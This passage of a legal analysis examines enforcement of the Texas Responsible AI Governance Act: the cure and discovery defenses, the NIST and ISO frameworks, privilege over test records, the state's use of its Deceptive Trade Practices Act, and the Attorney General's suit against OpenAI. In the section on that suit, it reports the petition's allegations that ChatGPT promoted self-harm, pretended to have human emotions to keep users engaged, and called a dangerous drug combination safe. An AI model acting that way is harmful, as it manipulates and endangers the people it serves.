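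### What substantial compliance could require

NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone who uses it. It has four functions, which the employer in the example might carry out as follows:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the hiring tool, who may change its settings and who must approve a change.
- **Map:** record what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, including age discrimination.
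- **Measure:** test whether the tool treats older applicants differently, and keep the results.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about each risk, correct faults and switch the tool off if necessary.

The Generative AI Profile applies these functions to systems that generate text, images and other content. NIST wrote it under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). The profile describes 12 risks, including false output that sounds confident, harmful bias, privacy breaches and abusive content, and suggests more than 200 actions to address them.

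The Profile consists of suggestions, which a company can hardly "comply" with as it would with a rule, and the Act does not define "substantially". Some vendors overstate what the Profile requires. RiskTemplate (2026), for instance, describes red-team exercises as "required" under one of the Profile's items, although NIST only suggests them. A court would more likely ask whether the company had carried out all four functions, considered the risks relevant to its system, and had reasons for leaving out any important action. The violation itself shouldn't disprove compliance, because then no company could ever use (D).

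It is also unclear when the company must comply with a framework. Infonaligy, an IT vendor, assumes it must comply at the time of the alleged violation. The time of the internal review seems a better choice, because the condition is attached to that review. Otherwise, a company that adopted a framework after a failure, and then found that failure through its new review, would get no credit.

The Act refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, so the standard can change without any action by Texas. The 2024 edition was still in use in March 2026, when the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matched it to a list of security controls. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints NIST's statement that it will add risks and suggested actions in future revisions. A company still using an old edition could argue that the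 edition counts as another recognized framework, but updating would be safer.

The Profile may not suit the hiring tool, because software that only scores résumés does not generate content. The obvious alternative is NIST's general framework, which should easily qualify as another nationally recognized framework. Many law firms wrongly cite this general framework as the one named in the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, probably qualifies too. The filed bill listed it by name, followed by "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework", which implies that the drafters considered it one. The committee removed the name but kept the general phrase. The Attorney General could argue that the removal was deliberate, but the committee more likely thought the name unnecessary. Unlike NIST's framework, the standard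 allows independent auditors to certify a company. A certificate would be useful evidence if it covered the system in question.

Written policies alone are unlikely to be enough. Mushahwar, Wagner and Kaletka (2026) warn in *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* that companies also need audit logs and model inventories. For the hiring tool, the most useful records would be the test plans and results, a note of what managers did about them, and a dated log of who changed the settings. Ferraro and Saber also recommend recording each system's intended purpose, which could help show that the recruiters were acting against company policy.

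### Test records as evidence against the company

To use the discovery defense, a company has to show that it found a violation. If the defense fails, the company's test report may be the state's best evidence, because it shows both the violation and the date the company learned of it. The report could also be used under other laws that have no matching defense. Before any suit, the Attorney General can also demand performance metrics and information about known limitations.

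Legal privilege gives only partial protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, such as the age setting in the hiring tool. Copying a lawyer on a routine test report does not make the report privileged.

The company also cannot easily rely on a test while keeping it secret. To prove discovery under (B), it has to show the court what it tested and what it found, and if it uses part of a privileged report, it risks having to disclose the rest. It is safer to write a dated, factual test report that the company is prepared to hand over, and to put its lawyers' advice on whether the facts amount to a violation in a separate memo.

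## How far the defenses restrain the Attorney General

TRAIGA provides the cure period and the discovery defense. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection law, has neither, and Paxton brought most of his technology cases under it. A company's protection therefore depends partly on which law the Attorney General sues under.

### How lawyers rate the Act

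Ferraro and Saber think TRAIGA makes it easy to investigate a company but difficult to penalize one, so they expect the state to review many businesses and punish few. The cure period, the defenses and the intent requirement seem to leave a company acting in good faith with little to fear.

The investigations are more worrying. In Ferraro and Saber's example, one Texan complains that a chatbot censors speech in violation of the First Amendment. The complaint need not be sworn or verified. The Attorney General can then send demands to the Texas company that offers the chatbot and the out-of-state firm that developed the model. The claim would almost certainly fail under the Act's "sole intent" test, but both companies would still have to collect documents and pay lawyers. The penalties are also hard to predict, as Goodwin warned.

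The intent requirement probably protects ordinary companies more than the defenses do. It protects a company that has done nothing to qualify for it, while a defense matters only if the state can prove a violation. A lender whose software accidentally turns down more applicants of one race has no violation to cure or discover. The defenses matter more for missed health care disclosures and biometric violations, which don't depend on bad intent.

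A timely cure prevents the suit, while a denial of intent raises a question of fact that may take a full trial to settle.

### What the DTPA gives the state

The DTPA forbids "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) says Paxton's office believes it can sue even if no consumer relied on a statement or was harmed. The office's suit against the gaming platform Roblox cites a 2009 blog post and a 2013 interview. Its suit against the health software company Epic Systems includes a DTPA claim that never mentions consumers. Bracewell and Syed's firm defended Google against Texas, so they have some reason to stress the law's reach, but the petitions they cite support their description.

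The general ban on deception has no intent requirement. The state must contact a company at least seven days before suing and tell it in general terms what it allegedly did wrong. Section 17.47, reproduced in Justia's *2025 Texas Statutes* (2025), lets the state skip this notice if it thinks the company would evade service or destroy records, or in an emergency. A company that fixes everything on the day it receives notice can still face an injunction and penalties.

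The penalty under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act is up to $10,000 per violation, with no minimum. A court may add up to $250,000 if the conduct was calculated to take money or property from consumers aged 65 or older, and it may order compensation for people who lost money. In setting the penalty, the judge or jury must consider how serious the violation was, whether the company knew its conduct was illegal, and how much is necessary to deter future violations. Prompt repairs and careful testing could therefore reduce the penalty but would not defeat the claim.

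Companies have had some success with other arguments. Bracewell and Syed report that:

- Google persuaded an appeals court in January 2025 that Texas courts lacked jurisdiction over it, though the case later settled;
- the state dropped its case against the television maker LG, without giving up the right to refile, after LG raised a similar objection;
- TikTok had a case moved from Galveston County to Travis County;
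- courts refused emergency orders against Samsung and TCL, but granted one against Hisense.

None of these arguments depends on how well a company manages its AI. Cases against technology companies also tend to settle before a court rules on penalties. Google, for example, settled claims over location, browsing and biometric data for $1.375 billion in 2025.

### Whether TRAIGA blocks a DTPA suit

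Nothing in TRAIGA expressly prevents the state from suing under the DTPA over the same conduct. Chapter 552 overrides local AI rules and gives private citizens no basis to sue for a violation of the chapter "or any other law", but the Act has no similar clause limiting the Attorney General. Section 17.43 of the DTPA makes that law's remedies additional to those of other laws, though it restricts double recovery for the same act.

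A company's best counterargument is that curing a violation also protects it from a DTPA suit over the same conduct. The cure provision, Section 552.104, forbids the Attorney General to "bring an action against the person" during the 60 days or after a cure, and does not limit that ban to actions under TRAIGA. The discovery defense is worded more narrowly and covers only "an action under this section".

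The argument is reasonable but probably too broad. Read literally, section 552.104 would stop the Attorney General from suing the company over anything, including unpaid taxes. A court would have to limit the section, and the simplest way is to apply it only to suits under TRAIGA. The Attorney General can also avoid the problem by never sending a TRAIGA notice. He must send one once he "determines" that someone has violated the Act, but he can sue under a different law without making that determination.

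A company could also argue that TRAIGA, as a specific law about AI, should prevail over the DTPA, a general law about deception. Courts usually apply that principle only when two laws conflict, and a company can obey both of these. Most of TRAIGA's bans concern what a company meant its system to do, while the DTPA concerns what the company led people to believe.

The Texas Legislature's enrolled Act left the penalty clause of the state's older biometric law unchanged. Texas can therefore apparently still sue over biometric data under that law, as it did against Meta, without relying on the DTPA or giving the defendant 60 days to cure.

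### Demands for documents

The Attorney General's office can issue a civil investigative demand under TRAIGA only after it receives a complaint through the online form. Under the DTPA, it needs no complaint and may send a demand to any person it "believes" may have documents relevant to an investigation of a possible violation.

The leading decision on this power is *Office of the Attorney General v. PFLAG, Inc.*, which the Supreme Court of Texas issued in March 2026. PFLAG, a nonprofit that supports LGBTQ+ people and their families, had joined a lawsuit against the state's ban on gender-transition treatments for minors. Its director said in an affidavit that families were asking about "alternative avenues to maintain care in Texas". Paxton's office suspected that some doctors were providing banned treatments and billing insurers for something else, which could violate the DTPA. It demanded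 the documents behind the affidavit.

PFLAG replied that the families had asked only about lawful care. After a trial, the district court accepted that explanation and set aside most of the demand. The supreme court reversed, holding that the office needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recipient may have relevant material, but need not prove it. A judge may not refuse a demand just because the investigation looks unpromising, and will rarely need to hear evidence. The recipient can still object that the demand is too broad, seeks privileged material, or is arbitrary, harassing or punitive.

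Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AG Watch* that the decision makes DTPA demands harder to challenge early. The decision matters for AI companies partly because PFLAG was not itself suspected of deceiving anyone. By the same reasoning, the Attorney General could seek test results from an outside firm that had examined a chatbot, or complaints from a business that used it.

The court stressed that the office may use or disclose documents obtained through a DTPA demand only when necessary to enforce the DTPA. A company could therefore object if those documents later appeared in a TRAIGA case.

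Paxton had used consumer protection law to investigate AI companies before TRAIGA took effect. *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers*, by the law firm Hudson Cook, describes his demands to chatbot companies that he suspected of misleading children about mental health services. He continued in May 2026, when he sent Meta a demand about whether it had misrepresented its use of private data from its AI glasses (Crowell & Moring, *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*, 2026). TRAIGA may not have been an option then, because the legislature had given him until September to put the complaint form online.

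### The suit against OpenAI

On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that links to the petition, lists two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a 2023 law. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Smalley and Klibanoff, 2026) mentions no TRAIGA claim either.

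In its DTPA count, Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers and misrepresented how reliable it is. Texas also alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety" and pretends to have human emotions to keep people engaged. The petition cites a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. It also cites shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose alleged perpetrators had used ChatGPT.

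The SCOPE Act bars online services from sharing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission, and requires them to give parents tools for managing a child's account. Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check ages, that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it, and that OpenAI does not provide the required tools to verified parents.

The state wants civil penalties, the surrender of OpenAI's gains, and an injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT. It also wants OpenAI to get approval from a court-appointed evaluator before releasing any new model in Texas. OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve its safeguards, and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny published its account the next day.

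TRAIGA also covers self-harm, but a claim under it would have been much harder to win because Paxton would have had to prove OpenAI's intent. Under the DTPA, he can argue that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. To sue under TRAIGA on October 23, he would also have had to send a notice by August 24, and OpenAI could have tried to cure the alleged violation in the meantime.

These advantages may not be the whole explanation. At least two of the incidents in the petition happened in 2025, before TRAIGA took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* describes a suit against Snap in the same county under the same two laws, so the office may also have reused a familiar approach. The state could still send OpenAI a TRAIGA notice and add a claim later.

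The Attorney General also chooses whom to sue. Klibanoff points out that Altman competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's Senate campaign. Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes that people made with Musk's chatbot Grok. A TRAIGA case over Grok would have been difficult anyway because of the "sole intent" test for deepfakes.

### What 1,000 violations could cost

The DTPA is not always the more expensive law for a defendant. These are the possible penalties for 1,000 violations, leaving out TRAIGA's daily amounts and the DTPA's addition for older consumers:

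| Result | Penalty |
|---|---|
| DTPA judgment | Up to $10 million |
| TRAIGA, cured in time | $0 |
| TRAIGA, curable but not cured | $10 million to $12 million |
| TRAIGA, uncurable | $80 million to $200 million |

TRAIGA's minimum penalty for a curable violation equals the DTPA's ordinary maximum. An Attorney General with strong evidence of intent and a violation the company cannot cure would have a financial reason to use TRAIGA. In most other cases, the DTPA is safer for him because the company cannot avoid liability by curing the violation.

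A thousand violations may be a low count for a popular product. Crowell & Moring report that in March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under that state's unfair practices law, at $5,000 per violation, which works out to 75,000 violations.

### Where the defenses still matter

The DTPA is much less useful to the state when a company hasn't deceived anyone. For example, an employer whose recruiters set a hiring tool to reject older applicants may have made no public statement about the tool. TRAIGA's discrimination ban fits that conduct far better, but if the Attorney General uses it, the employer gets the cure period and possibly the discovery defense.

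Even here the protection is incomplete, because if the employer's job advertisements promised equal treatment, the state could call that promise deceptive. The Epic Systems suit suggests that Paxton's office would not have worried about whether job applicants were consumers. Courts may define "consumer" more narrowly. TikTok has argued that users of its free platform are not "consumers" under the DTPA, and Bracewell and Syed wrote in February 2026 that the Texas Supreme Court had not yet decided the question.

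Good testing records can also help in a case under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, by showing that a claim about a product was accurate when the company made it or that the company did not know it was breaking the law. But a report that a chatbot often gives dangerous advice would be very damaging if the company kept advertising the chatbot as safe. In September 2024, Texas settled with a health care AI company over allegedly false statements about its products. A company that tests its systems should therefore show the results to whoever writes its advertising.

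### The enforcement record so far

No notice, demand or suit under TRAIGA appears to have become public. Crowell & Moring's May 2026 survey of Texas technology cases describes none, and Driscoll knew of no suit as of June.

This is only weak evidence that the Act has had no effect. The complaint form was not due until September. The Act also doesn't require the Attorney General to publish notices, so a company could receive one and cure the violation without ever appearing in a public record.

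### What may change in 2027

Nathan Johnson takes over from Paxton in January 2027. He wants to concentrate on consumer protection and rebuild the office, according to *Texas' new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection* (Asch, 2026). The office will probably keep using the DTPA, the state's main consumer protection law, though it could also pay more attention to complaints under TRAIGA. Klibanoff reports that Johnson will review cases he considers politicized, but it is unclear whether he would include the OpenAI suit.

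The legislature also returns in January and could amend the Act. Defining "uncurable" would make the cure period much more predictable. Barring the Attorney General from suing under the DTPA over a cured violation would restrain him more than any of the Act's current defenses.

Congress could displace the Act altogether, though Ferraro and Saber note that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws dropped out of the federal budget bill in 2025. When Governor Abbott signed TRAIGA, he wrote in a statement attached to the Texas Legislature's text that if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct executive agencies to protect the state's federal funding. Such an instruction would probably not bind the Attorney General, whom Texans elect separately.

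A federal ban on state AI laws would remove TRAIGA's defenses along with its prohibitions. Texas could still sue AI companies under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, as it did with OpenAI, unless the ban also covered general consumer protection laws.
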